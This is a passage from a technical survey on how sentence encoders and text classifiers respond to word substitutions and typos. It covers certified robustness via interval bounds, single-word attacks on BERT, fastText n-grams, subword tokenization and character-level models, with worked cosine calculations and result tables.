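Researchers gave a five-layer network the sentence "the film's performances were awesome" and replaced "awesome" with "cool", "okay", "underwhelming" or "the worst". At each layer, they summed the absolute differences between the old and new coordinates. The averaged word embeddings showed no meaningful distinction between the four replacements. The differences grew with depth, and the negative replacements moved increasingly far from the original.

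This is weak evidence for selective magnification. It comes from one short sentence, where averaging dilutes the effect of a single-word edit only slightly. The measure also doesn't account for the length of the vectors. A layer that doubled all its outputs would double every difference, including the gap between "okay" and "the worst", without making the two easier to tell apart. A better test would compare how much a harmful replacement and a harmless one each move the vector relative to its length.

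The accuracy figures do not fit the explanation well either. The deep network raised accuracy over a linear classifier on the same kind of average from 83.6% to 86.3% on single sentences from film reviews, but only from 89.0% to 89.4% on whole IMDB reviews. Magnification should have helped most on long texts, where dilution is greatest, although long reviews often repeat their verdict, which may have left little to gain. Accuracy on single sentences was also best with two or three layers, while the differences in the test sentence kept growing with more layers.

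Unlike a linear classifier, extra layers let the effect of one word depend on which other words are present, so "not" could in principle push a sentence containing "good" towards negative and one containing "bad" towards positive. The trained network did not learn this. It correctly labelled "this movie was not good" negative, but gave "this movie was not bad" the same label. Iyyer and colleagues found that "not" by itself was a strong sign of a negative label. A recursive network, which follows the sentence's grammar, also got the second sentence wrong, though by less.

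A layer that widens the gap between "loved" and "despised" may also widen the gap between "loved" and a badly scored synonym, so magnifying these differences would not necessarily make a classifier safer.

### Checking every combination of synonyms

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested almost the same architecture against an attacker who may replace every word. Their simplest model for IMDB averages the word vectors and passes the result through a two-layer network. A second model averages the outputs of a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short stretches of text, and a third averages those of an LSTM, which processes the words in order.

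The second task was to classify sentence pairs from SNLI by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One model sums the word vectors of each sentence, and the other adds attention between the two sentences. The attacker may change only the second sentence.

Each word can be replaced by any of up to eight near neighbours in a table of "counter-fitted" vectors, which researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. A language model then rules out substitutes that make the text much less probable. Even so, half of the IMDB reviews have at least $10^{31}$ permitted versions. Giving all neighbouring words the same vector would make a model immune to these substitutions, but chains of neighbours connect words with very different meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, more than 19,000 would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and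 "terrible".

Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network.

1. For each word and each coordinate, take the smallest and largest values among the word and its substitutes. These limits form a box around their vectors.
2. Average the lower limits over all words, and likewise the upper limits. The result is a box that contains every possible sentence average.
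3. For a linear step $a \cdot x + b$ with limits $l$ and $u$ on $x$, the output lies within $|a| \cdot (u-l)/2$ of $a \cdot (l+u)/2 + b$, where $|a|$ has the absolute values of $a$.
4. For ReLU, apply the function to both limits.
5. If the final limits leave only the correct label possible, no permitted combination of substitutes can change it. This is a certificate.

A sentence can be safe even when the method fails to certify it, because the box also contains points that are neither the original word's vector nor a substitute's. Suppose "helpful", at (1, 0), can be replaced by "kind", at (0, 1), and the other nine words are at (0, 0) with no substitutes. If the classifier adds the two coordinates of the mean and subtracts 0.05, both versions score +0.05. But the box around the two vectors also includes (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the computed limits are −0.05 and +0.15. The method cannot certify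 the sentence because these limits have opposite signs.

Training can make the boxes tighter. Jia and colleagues minimized a weighted combination of the ordinary error and the worst error the limits allow, and gradually widened the boxes from a single point to full size. They also applied a learned transformation to each GloVe vector before computing the boxes. Without this transformation, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the IMDB development set.

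They compared this certified training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly substituted copies of each training text. In each table cell, the first figure is the accuracy after a search for harmful substitutions, and the second is the share of texts with a certificate. The true accuracy against the worst permitted substitutions lies between the two.

| Model | Normal training | Augmentation | Certified training |
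|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

Plain averaging over hundreds of words gave almost no protection. After normal training, accuracy under attack was about 8% for the CNN on IMDB and 41% for the summing model on SNLI. Augmentation raised these to at most 35% and 71%, and certified training reached 75% on both tasks. The lower accuracy on IMDB after normal training is consistent with the limit $k\delta/n$, since a long review has many words to change. But the tasks differ too, so the gap does not show that summing is safer than averaging.

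The number of words changed supports the same explanation. Against the normally trained CNN, the search sometimes needed only a couple of substitutions, such as "discovered" for "found", but it often needed many, including fifteen in one review. After certified training, the search almost always either succeeded with a couple of substitutions or failed.

Certified training also made the model's confidence a better guide to its robustness. Of the texts whose predictions an attack flipped, the certified CNN had been more than 70% confident about only 14%, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN. A large score indicates robustness only if the word scores cannot change by similar amounts.

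Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% for the IMDB CNN and from 83% to 79% for the summing model on SNLI. Some substitutes were poor synonyms. In the published examples, "badly written" became "desperately written" and the "worst" writing became the "toughest". The attack figures for normal training therefore include some texts that would puzzle a human reader, and certified training pushed the models to keep the same prediction despite some real differences in meaning.

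### A limited number of substitutions

Attackers rarely rewrite a whole review, so Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit the attacker to changing a few words or characters. They take all versions of the text with a single substitution and find the smallest convex shape that contains them and the original. For a budget of three substitutions, they scale this shape up by a factor of three, keeping the original fixed, so that it contains every version with up to three substitutions. A single box around all the permitted texts would be too loose, because it would also include texts with every word changed.

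The table shows the accuracy of small convolutional networks on sentences from film reviews with up to three substitutions. Each substitution is a typo that replaces a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. Because so few substitutions were allowed, the researchers could often try every permitted text and compare the result with that of HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its edits.

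| Training | Synonyms, HotFlip | Synonyms, every version | Typos, HotFlip | Typos, every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.3 | 69.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| On HotFlip attacks | 76.8 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Certified | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Replacing three words with synonyms lowered the normally trained word model's accuracy from 84.8% to 69.8%. Accuracy fell much further when Jia and colleagues allowed every word to change. The two experiments used different datasets and synonym lists, but the difference is in the direction the $k\delta/n$ limit predicts. Three replacements were still enough to change the decision in some easy cases. One model changed its label when "rarely provides" became "rarely gives".

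A model can remain vulnerable even when an attack fails. In the typo columns, the model trained on HotFlip attacks had 74.9% accuracy when tested with HotFlip, but only 25.8% under an exhaustive check. A sentence had up to 1.4 million versions with typos, compared with at most 5,136 with synonyms, so HotFlip missed many more of the typo versions that caused errors.

The choice of word vectors also affects how many sentences the method can certify. Replacing GloVe with counter-fitted vectors raised the share of sentences certified against one synonym swap by up to 33.2 points, even after normal training. Synonyms lie closer together in the counter-fitted vectors, so the shape enclosing them is smaller. Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen in deeper networks but tested only shallow ones.

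### Later certificates

The 2019 results are now a baseline. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how steeply each output can change with each input. If $M_{ij}$ is the largest possible slope of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, and an edit moves input $j$ by $d_j$, then

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|d_j| .$$

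This generalizes the linear case, where the slopes are the weights divided by $n$. Training penalizes large values of $M_{ij}$. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% certified robust accuracy on IMDB, about 16.7% higher than with interval bounds.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on curvature, the rate at which the slopes change, and report 90.7% on Yahoo, about 23.4% above the slope method. Their formula for the guarantee adds a positive curvature term to the sum above. Since $M_{ij}$ already limits the slope everywhere, this term can only loosen the bound, so any real gain must come from the penalty's effect on training. These percentages are hard to compare with those of Jia and colleagues because the later papers define substitutes by distance between vectors, without a language-model filter.

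Interval limits become too loose in deep networks, so large language models need a different method. *CluCERT* (2025) uses smoothing, which derives a guarantee from a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of a text. It makes 1,000 copies of each input by substituting words and reports how accuracy falls as more words are changed.

Most certificates cover only a fixed list of substitutes. Bouri and Saoud call this unrealistic, because an attacker can use any word.

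### How often one word is enough

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, drop the list and allow any word in the vocabulary. For each word $v$ they define $\kappa(v)$ as the share of correctly classified sentences whose label changes when $v$ replaces some word in them. Their robustness measure is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\kappa(v),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. So $\rho$ is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which the label survives wherever the word goes.

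Computing $\rho$ exactly for two BERT classifiers took 197 and 115 hours on a graphics processor. It was 90.9% for news topics and 83.8% for film reviews. Even with a $\rho$ of 90.9%, about 2,700 of the roughly 30,000 words in the vocabulary can flip the label of an average news sentence. The most powerful 0.1% of words could flip up to 38.7% of the news sentences and 49.4% of the film reviews. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly changed the label of business news to technology.

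Many of these flips are correct, because $\rho$ does not require the edit to preserve the sentence's meaning. If "rude" replaces "helpful", a sentiment classifier should change its label, but $\rho$ counts the change as a weakness.

Xu and colleagues therefore also ran an attack that tries the fifty words with the highest $\kappa$ and accepts a flip only if the new sentence stays similar to the old one. They measured similarity with a sentence encoder and required a cosine above 0.8, which a sentence with a changed opinion word could easily pass. Better evidence came from human annotators, who judged that 87% of the altered news texts and 93% of the altered film reviews kept their original label. The attack succeeded on 82.7% and 93.5% of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly.

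They then retrained the classifiers on sentences with one word replaced. The results for BERT changed as follows, with $\rho$ estimated by a faster search that misses some flips.

| Dataset | $\rho$, training sentences | $\rho$, test sentences | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.5 → 97.4 | 90.1 → 94.1 | 82.7 → 33.7 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 86.4 → 99.8 | 77.2 → 83.1 | 93.5 → 61.8 |
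| Film reviews (SST2) | 74.7 → 90.0 | 76.6 → 80.5 | 82.1 → 68.8 |
| Hate speech | 72.6 → 96.6 | 71.4 → 92.5 | 92.1 → 64.4 |

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, improved by similar amounts on $\rho$, and accuracy on unaltered text changed little for either model. The 99.8% for film reviews is suspicious, though, because it means that almost no word, however negative, could change the label of a positive training sentence. Since the test figure rose only to 83.1%, the classifier had probably memorized many of its training labels. The retraining may also have encouraged it to ignore real changes of meaning, since some of the new examples were made by putting a word typical of another label into a sentence and keeping the old label.

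## What a misspelling does to word tables, word pieces and character n-grams

The calculations so far assumed that the new word has its own vector. "Kind" and "rude" do, but "hlepful" may not. In that case, some encoders use one stand-in vector for every word missing from their vocabulary, some build a vector from fragments of the spelling, and some split the word into shorter pieces that have their own vectors. This step comes before pooling and determines the size of the change that pooling then dilutes.

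### The unknown-word token

A word-level model has no entry for "hlepful", so it uses its unknown-word token. A ready-made table such as word2vec may have no such token, so the program needs another rule. When Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) tested word2vec in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, they gave missing words a vector of zeros.

Giving the misspelled "helpful" a vector of zeros has the same effect on the hotel sentence as deleting the word. If all word vectors have length 1 and all cosines between them are 0.3, as before, the averaged vector has a cosine of 0.990 with the original. If the typo instead gets an unknown-word vector at right angles to the other words' vectors, the cosine is 0.974. Replacing "helpful" with "rude" gave 0.992 when the two words had a cosine of 0.7, so the typo moves the sentence vector further than the opposite word does under either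 rule.

The same lookup also makes the encoder undersensitive. "Hlepful" and "rdue" get the same unknown-word vector, so "very hlepful staff" and "very rdue staff" are identical inputs to every later stage, including a classifier. In the earlier example, where every word except "helpful" scored 0, the typo leaves the text with a tenth of the unknown-word token's score. Even a slightly positive or negative score for that token therefore decides the label of every such sentence whose only opinion word contains a typo.

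The damage is predictable, though, which helped the word-level classifier against Pruthi and colleagues' attack. Typos that spell another word are an exception. If someone types "form" for "from", the encoder looks up the vector for "form", and nothing marks it as an error.

A table built from enough informal text may also contain the misspelling itself. In *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?*, Nguyen and Grieve (2020) trained word vectors on 269 million Reddit comments. Their vocabulary had 576,000 entries that each occurred at least twenty times, including "myslef" and "existance". Such spellings have their own vectors, so they are not replaced by the unknown-word token.

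### Building a word from character n-grams

FastText, which Facebook released in 2016, extends skip-gram word2vec so that words with similar spellings share part of their vectors. It puts a boundary mark at each end of a word and extracts all character n-grams of three to six characters. It also treats the whole word as one more unit. If $G_w$ is the resulting set of units for word $w$ and $z_g$ is the learned vector of unit $g$, then the word's vector is

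$$v_w = \sum_{g \in G_w} z_g .$$

fastText has no whole-word vector for an unseen word, but it can still add up the vectors of the word's n-grams. To save memory, it assigns n-grams to two million slots, so unrelated n-grams occasionally share a vector.

With its two boundary marks, "helpful" has nine characters. It therefore contains 22 n-grams, of which seven have length three, six have length four, five have length five and four have length six. An n-gram survives a swap only if it contains neither of the swapped letters.

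| Length | N-grams in "helpful" | Also in "hlepful" | Also in "helfpul" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | `pfu`, `ful`, `ul>` | `<he`, `hel`, `ul>` |
| 4 | 6 | `pful`, `ful>` | `<hel` |
| 5 | 5 | `pful>` | none |
| 6 | 4 | none | none |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 4 |

The swap in "hlepful" is near the start and leaves a run of five characters intact at the end. The swap in "helfpul" is in the middle and leaves two shorter runs, which together contain fewer n-grams.

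Longer words keep a larger share of their n-grams when two neighbouring letters are swapped. A word of $L$ letters, for $L$ of at least four, has $4L - 6$ n-grams. At most $n+1$ n-grams of length $n$ contain at least one of the swapped letters, so for lengths 3 to 6 a swap destroys at most $4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 22$ n-grams, however long the word is. "Accommodating" has 46 n-grams, and the typo "accomomdating" keeps 24 of them, or 52%. "Hlepful" and "helfpul" keep 27% and 18% of the n-grams in "helpful".

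Some fastText vectors are more sensitive to misspellings. According to *Misspelling Semantics In Thai* (2022), the pretrained Thai vectors use only n-grams of length five. With that setting, "helpful" has five n-grams. The misspelling "hlepful" shares one of them and "helfpul" shares none, so the vector for "helfpul" is no more similar to the vector for "helpful" than a random string's would be.

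The share of surviving n-grams converts into a cosine if all n-gram vectors have the same length and any two different ones have the same cosine. Let $u$ be the cosine between two words of equal length with no n-gram in common. If $k$ of $N$ n-grams survive, and the whole-word vector is left aside, the cosine between the word and its misspelling is

$$u + \frac{k}{N}(1 - u).$$

The cosine between "hlepful" and "helpful" is therefore 27% of the way from the cosine for an unrelated word to 1. With $u = 0.3$, it is 0.49. If the word vectors are scaled to length 1 and averaged, the hotel sentence with "hlepful" has a cosine of 0.986 with the original. Using an unrelated word instead gives 0.981, and using "rude" gives 0.992. The n-grams recover part of the loss, but the typo still changes the sentence vector more than the opposite word does. The longer typo "accomomdating" would give 0.991 in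 the same position.

The fastText papers differ on whether a word's vector is the sum or the average of its n-gram vectors. Bojanowski and colleagues define it as a sum, but later write that for an unseen word they "simply average". *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018) also describes a sum. The choice does not affect the cosine between two words, but it matters in a sentence because summing gives long words longer vectors, while averaging many dissimilar n-gram vectors gives them shorter ones. A typo in a long word therefore changes the sentence vector more when n-gram vectors are summed, unless the encoder rescales the word vectors before pooling them.

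A third formula, from *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017), affects misspellings more. It adds the word's own whole-word vector to the average of its n-gram vectors. For "helpful", the whole-word vector then has the same weight as all 22 n-gram vectors together, instead of the weight of one. If all these vectors are at right angles and equally long, the cosine between "helpful" and an unseen "hlepful" falls from 0.27 to 0.06. Training will change both numbers, but a large whole-word part clearly lowers the similarity between a word and a misspelling that the model has never seen.

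### Words that look alike

N-grams don't show whether two words are spelled alike by accident. "Compute" and "commute" share 6 of their 22 n-grams, as many as "helpful" shares with its misspelling "hlepful". "Unhelpful" contains 18 of the 22 n-grams in "helpful", three times as many as "hlepful" does. Based on spelling alone, fastText would therefore place "helpful" much closer to its opposite than to its misspelling.

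Training can partly correct this for words in the training data. "Commute" occurs often enough for its whole-word vector to pull it towards trains and traffic and away from computers. "Hlepful" has no such vector, so its position depends entirely on the n-grams it still shares with "helpful". All six come from the end of the word, and three also occur in "harmful".

Endings can dominate a word's vector even when the word is spelled correctly. Bojanowski and colleagues removed each n-gram from a word in turn and measured which removal changed the vector most. For "kindness" it was "ness", ahead of "kind", but for "politeness" it was "polite". Consistent with the "kindness" result, fastText scored higher than skip-gram on English analogy questions about grammatical form (74.9% against 70.1%) but slightly lower on questions about meaning (77.8% against 78.5%). In German, its accuracy on questions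 about meaning was 62.3%, against 66.5% for skip-gram.

An encoder that ignores certain spelling differences will confuse any real words that differ only in those ways. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, tested an extreme case by keeping each word's first and last letters and sorting the rest alphabetically. "Helpful", "hlepful" and "helfpul" all become "heflpul", so a word table built on these sorted forms would be unaffected by swaps among a word's inner letters. Of the 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, only 1,372 shared a sorted form with another word.

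That share, about 0.1%, understates the problem, because the affected words include common ones such as "form" and "from". Sperduti and Moreo found 2.55 million sentences containing at least one affected word. When they hid that word and left the rest of the sentence intact, BERT ranked the right candidate first 96.6% of the time. Context therefore resolves most of the confusion, but a static table doesn't use context, so it would give "form" and "from" the same vector in every sentence.

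### Misspellings that the model has seen

Nguyen and Grieve compared fastText with skip-gram, which does not use the letters in a word, on 794 pairs of spellings. They trained both models on the Reddit comments and on 14.1 million tweets from the London area, then measured the cosine between the two spellings in each pair. The figures are averages over both collections.

| Change | Example | fastText | Skip-gram |
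|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | myslef | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Common misspelling | existance | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Neighbouring key | intetesting | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Missing vowels | grl | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Repeated letters | andddddd | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Dropped "g" | goin | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| British or American | flavour | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Random pair of words | | 0.14 | 0.12 |

For accidental errors, sharing n-grams brought no visible benefit, and skip-gram ranked the correct spelling better than fastText did. When a word had swapped letters, its nearest neighbour was the correct spelling 52% of the time with skip-gram and 41% with fastText in the Reddit vectors, and 30% and 20% in the Twitter vectors. Nguyen and Grieve did not tune either model, so the gap may depend on the settings.

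The two models tied because every spelling in the test occurred at least twenty times in each collection, which was enough for skip-gram to learn from context that "myslef" occurs where "myself" does. Random pairs have a cosine of 0.14, and from that baseline n-gram overlap alone would give a typo like "hlepful" a cosine of about 0.37 with "helpful". This is well below the 0.64 measured for swapped letters, so most of the similarity in the table probably comes from context for both models. The experiment does not test typos that were absent from training, for which skip-gram has no vector.

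Bojanowski and colleagues compared fastText's similarity scores with human ratings, first using zero vectors for words missing from the training data and then using the sums of their n-gram vectors. The rank correlation rose from 64 to 70 on one German test and from 60 to 66 on a Russian one, but only from 46 to 47 on rare English words. It did not fall on any of the ten tests. The missing words were spelled correctly, so all their n-grams were intact, and misspelled words should gain less from this method. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022) tested typos and found that, after letter swaps and neighbouring-key errors, fastText's vectors lay further from the originals than those of the paper's own method, which was designed to handle typos.

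The row for "goin" shows that more similarity is not always better. Skip-gram places "goin" well away from "going", which Nguyen and Grieve attribute to who drops the "g" and in what situations. FastText places the two closer together because they share most of their letters. This probably helps a search engine, but it removes information that a program studying dialect or tone could use. *Misspelling Semantics In Thai* likewise concludes that misspellings carry information useful for judging sentiment.

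### When one token becomes several

Subword tokenizers rarely need an unknown-word token because they can use shorter and shorter pieces. A misspelling can be split into pieces that don't resemble the original word, as happens with "inspird". BERT looks up each piece separately, with no link to its entry for "inspire".

The learned vectors do little to link a misspelling to the intended word. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) examined the input tables of six language models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The nearest neighbours of "run" were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark. These variants are common in ordinary text, so the models had many chances to learn that they are alike, but a particular typo may hardly ever occur.

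Splitting also gives the misspelled word more votes in the average. Suppose that a sentence has $n$ tokens and a typo turns one of them into $m$. The sentence now has $n + m - 1$ tokens, so under mean pooling without contextual mixing the word's share of the average rises from

$$\frac{1}{n} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{m}{n+m-1}.$$

In the hotel sentence, splitting the misspelled word into three pieces raises its share of the mean from 10% to 25% and lowers the share of each of the nine intact words from 10% to about 8%. If every piece has a cosine of 0.3 with all the other tokens and with "helpful", the sentence's cosine with the original is 0.968. Replacing "helpful" with a single unrelated token gave 0.981, so the split makes the drop about 1.7 times as large. A longer text still dilutes the typo, but in a hundred-token text its share is 2.9%, almost three times the 1% of the word it replaced.

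A misspelled word may usually split into fewer than three pieces. In Shravan's 110 short prompts, a one-letter typo raised the number of GPT-2 tokens by only 8% on average. That would add about 0.8 tokens to a ten-token sentence. If the correct word was a single token, the misspelled word would then make up about 17% of the sentence's tokens.

An encoder can avoid the extra weight by averaging the pieces within each word and then averaging the word vectors. The misspelled word then keeps its weight of $1/n$, although its vector is still wrong. *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?* (2023) averages the pieces to get one vector per word.

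Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024), in *Semantics or Spelling?*, also found that the fewer tokens a model used for a word, the more a one-character swap changed the word's contextual embedding. One possible explanation is that when a word has several tokens, some can survive the typo. "Robustness" consists of "robust" and "ness", so a typo in the first part can leave the second intact, whereas if "helpful" is a single token, a typo removes all of it.

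A small calculation supports this. It assumes that a word's vector is the mean of its piece vectors, that all piece vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the typo splits the damaged piece in two. The cosine between the correct and the misspelled word is then 0 if the correct word was one piece, 0.41 if it was two and 0.58 if it was three.

However, word length could produce the same pattern. Words with more tokens tend to be longer, and one swap damages a smaller part of a long word. FastText has no tokenizer of this kind, yet by the earlier count "accommodating" keeps 52% of its n-grams after a swap near the middle, while "helpful" keeps only 18%. Single-token words also tend to be common, so their correct forms appear especially often in a model's training data. Isolating the effect of surviving pieces would require comparing words of the same length and frequency that differ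 only in how the tokenizer splits them.

### Giving similar tokens similar vectors

If the trouble is that a token table ignores spelling, a model could compute each token's vector from its letters and leave the tokenizer alone. Shravan's Kronecker embeddings do this. Each combination of a byte and a position has its own coordinate, so an "e" in second place and an "e" in third place are unrelated. (An unaccented English letter is one byte.) A token of $L$ bytes has the value $1/\sqrt{L}$ in $L$ coordinates and zero elsewhere, and a learned matrix then converts this long vector to the width the model needs. Before that conversion, two tokens of equal length that differ in $k$ positions have the cosine

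$$\frac{L-k}{L}.$$

For "helpful" and "hlepful" this is 5/7, or 0.71. The position code and fastText's n-grams have quite different weaknesses, as a few pairs show.

| Pair | N-grams of the first word that survive | Cosine under the position code |
|---|---|---|
| helpful, hlepful | 6 of 22 | 0.71 |
| helpful, helfpul | 4 of 22 | 0.71 |
| helpful, elpful | 14 of 22 | 0 |
| helpful, unhelpful | 18 of 22 | 0 |
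| compute, commute | 6 of 22 | 0.86 |

Swapping two letters leaves the others in place, so the position code handles a swap well wherever it occurs. Dropping the first letter shifts every later letter by one place, which leaves no match under the position code but preserves most n-grams. Neither method separates typos from real words. For example, the position code places "commute" closer to "compute" than "hlepful" to "helpful".

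Shravan tested whether the position code makes a language model steadier. He trained two versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, one with an ordinary learned table and one with the position code. Both used the GPT-2 tokenizer, which split a misspelled word into the same pieces for each model. He gave each model 110 pairs of short prompts, ten in each of eleven categories, such as animals, geography and idioms. One prompt in each pair had a single wrong or swapped letter in one content word.

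| Measure | Learned table | Position code |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same most likely next token | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| KL divergence between the two predictions | 0.859 | 0.794 |
| Cosine between the final hidden states | 0.857 | 0.879 |
| Fall in log-probability of the original top token | 1.199 | 1.058 |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The final hidden state is the model's vector at the last position of the prompt, so the third row is the closest to a test of a sentence encoder. Shravan describes that result as a 2.6% improvement. The gap between the cosine and a perfect score of 1 shrank from 0.143 to 0.121, or by about 15%.

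All four measures favour the position code, but the differences are small. The first row amounts to 61 pairs against 52, and a difference of nine pairs out of 110 could be due to chance. Shravan compared only one trained model of each kind, although he had trained three. The position code did at least as well on the first measure in ten of the eleven categories. On KL divergence, Shravan says it is ahead in eight categories, but his figures show seven.

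The tokenizer may have limited the gain. The cosine of 0.71 applies when "hlepful" is a single token. If the tokenizer splits the word, position numbering restarts at one in each piece, and most of the match with "helpful" disappears. The position code can help only where a piece still has the right letters in the right positions.

Some of the position-code model's steadiness may come from differences other than its input vectors. The ordinary model used one table for both input and output. The position code does not allow this, so the other model had a separate output table and about three million more trainable parameters. It was also the better language model, with a 2.5% lower loss on unseen text across three training runs. Shravan designed the method himself and lists as a limitation the lack of a comparison with other character- or byte-based models.

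A prediction that stays the same when a typo is added can still be wrong. After "Practice makes", the model with the learned table predicted "perfect", but no longer did so when the prompt contained a typo. The model with the position code predicted "it" with and without the typo, which counts as a success on the first measure.

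## Whether encoders that read characters are more robust

A character-level encoder computes its representations from letters or bytes, so a typo cannot split a word into unrelated pieces. The similarity between its representations of "hlepful" and "helpful" depends on how the encoder combines the letters.

### What each design keeps after a letter swap

The simplest design learns a vector for every letter and represents a word as the mean of its letters' vectors. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) call their version meanChar in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. Because a mean ignores order, "hlepful", "helfpul" and "lufpleh" get exactly the same vector as "helpful".

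The semi-character code, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a little of a word's letter order. One block of coordinates marks the first letter, another marks the last, and a third counts how many times each letter appears in between. Rearranging the inner letters doesn't change the code, but moving the first or last letter does.

A wrong letter can change the output of both designs. The cosines below compare each changed word with "helpful". Those for the average are calculated on the assumption that letter vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

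| Changed word | Averaged letters | Semi-character code |
|---|---|---|
| hlepful (inner swap) | 1 | 1 |
| ehlpful (swap at the start) | 1 | 0.71 |
| heloful (neighbouring key) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| unhelpful | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The average of the character vectors places "unhelpful" closer to "helpful" than it places the typo "heloful". Both the average and the semi-character code also represent some different real words identically. The average gives all anagrams the same vector, so it can't distinguish "hotel" from "helot". The semi-character code distinguishes those two because their last letters differ, but it gives "today" and "toady" the same code.

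A convolutional network takes some account of order. It slides a set of filters along the word, each of which responds to runs of $k$ letters, and keeps each filter's largest response. If $x_i$ is the vector of letter $i$, filter $j$ contributes the coordinate

$$v_j = \max_i \tanh\Bigl(b_j + \sum_{r=1}^{k} a_{jr} \cdot x_{i+r-1}\Bigr),$$

where the $a_{jr}$ and $b_j$ are learned. ELMo, a sentence encoder from 2018, builds its word vectors in a similar way. The coordinate survives an edit if the run with the largest response is still there and no new run exceeds it. By the earlier count of n-grams, "hlepful" keeps three of the seven three-character runs in "helpful" but none of the six-character runs. Belinkov and Bisk's convolutional model has 1,000 filters, all six characters wide, so a swap in a short word may leave no run intact. Any stability then has to come from the learned weights.

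A recurrent network reads the letters one at a time and updates its state after each. Swapping the second and third letters can change every state from the second onwards, so this design does not guarantee robustness either.

Some transformers do not divide text into words. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) feeds the bytes of the text to an almost standard transformer. CANINE, a Google model from the same year, works on characters and shortens the sequence before most of its layers. The hotel sentence has 50 bytes, and a swap changes two of them. Attention can then spread that change to all the others.

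### How much the order of inner letters matters

Ignoring the order of a word's inner letters loses little in English, because readers and models rarely need it to tell words apart, as the word counts by Sperduti and Moreo showed. Sorting all the letters merges 13,904 words in the British National Corpus, about ten times as many as sorting only the inner ones, but BERT still ranked the right candidate first 97.0% of the time. A few pairs remain hard to distinguish. In sentences containing "spectre", BERT preferred it to "sceptre" only 39% of the time.

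Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia. One was trained on normal text, one on text with each word's inner letters sorted, and one on text with all of each word's letters sorted. Words of up to three letters were left unchanged. They tested the models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes rating the similarity of two sentences (STS-B) and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

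| Training text | Training steps | GLUE average | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 million | 0.712 | 0.851 | 0.195 |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.5 million | 0.675 | 0.827 | 0.106 |
| Inner letters sorted | 2 million | 0.709 | 0.838 | 0.138 |
| All letters sorted | 0.5 million | 0.694 | 0.827 | 0.072 |
| All letters sorted | 2 million | 0.694 | 0.823 | 0.083 |

Sperduti and Moreo conclude that longer training makes up for losing the order of a word's inner letters, while sorting all its letters permanently destroys information. The table supports this only loosely. The normal model had a quarter of the training and might also have improved with more. At half a million steps, the model with all letters sorted beat the one with inner letters sorted, although its input contains strictly less information. With one model per condition, differences of two or three hundredths may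 be due to chance.

The experiment suggests that a model can do without most of the information in the order of inner letters, at least in English. It does not show that a model can read typos, because sorting had already made "hlepful" and "helpful" identical before the text reached the tokenizer.

### Random noise in tagging and translation

Tests on noisy text mostly favour characters over word pieces, but both do badly without training on noise. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, began with morphological tagging, in which a model labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features. They applied three kinds of noise to English text:

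- swapping neighbouring letters, with a probability of 10% at each position;
- replacing 10% of the characters with random ones ("flips");
- scrambling the inner letters of every word.

The accuracy of a character-level recurrent network trained on clean text fell from about 95% to about 80% under all three. A convolutional network did much the same. Training on noisy text brought accuracy back above 90%.

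The difference between input units is clearer in translation. Heigold and colleagues translated German into English with two systems that built each word's vector with the same kind of recurrent network, one from characters and the other from word pieces. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Here swaps and flips had a probability of 5%, which damages roughly one word in four.

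| Noise in the test text | Word pieces, clean training | Characters, clean training | Word pieces, noisy training | Characters, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
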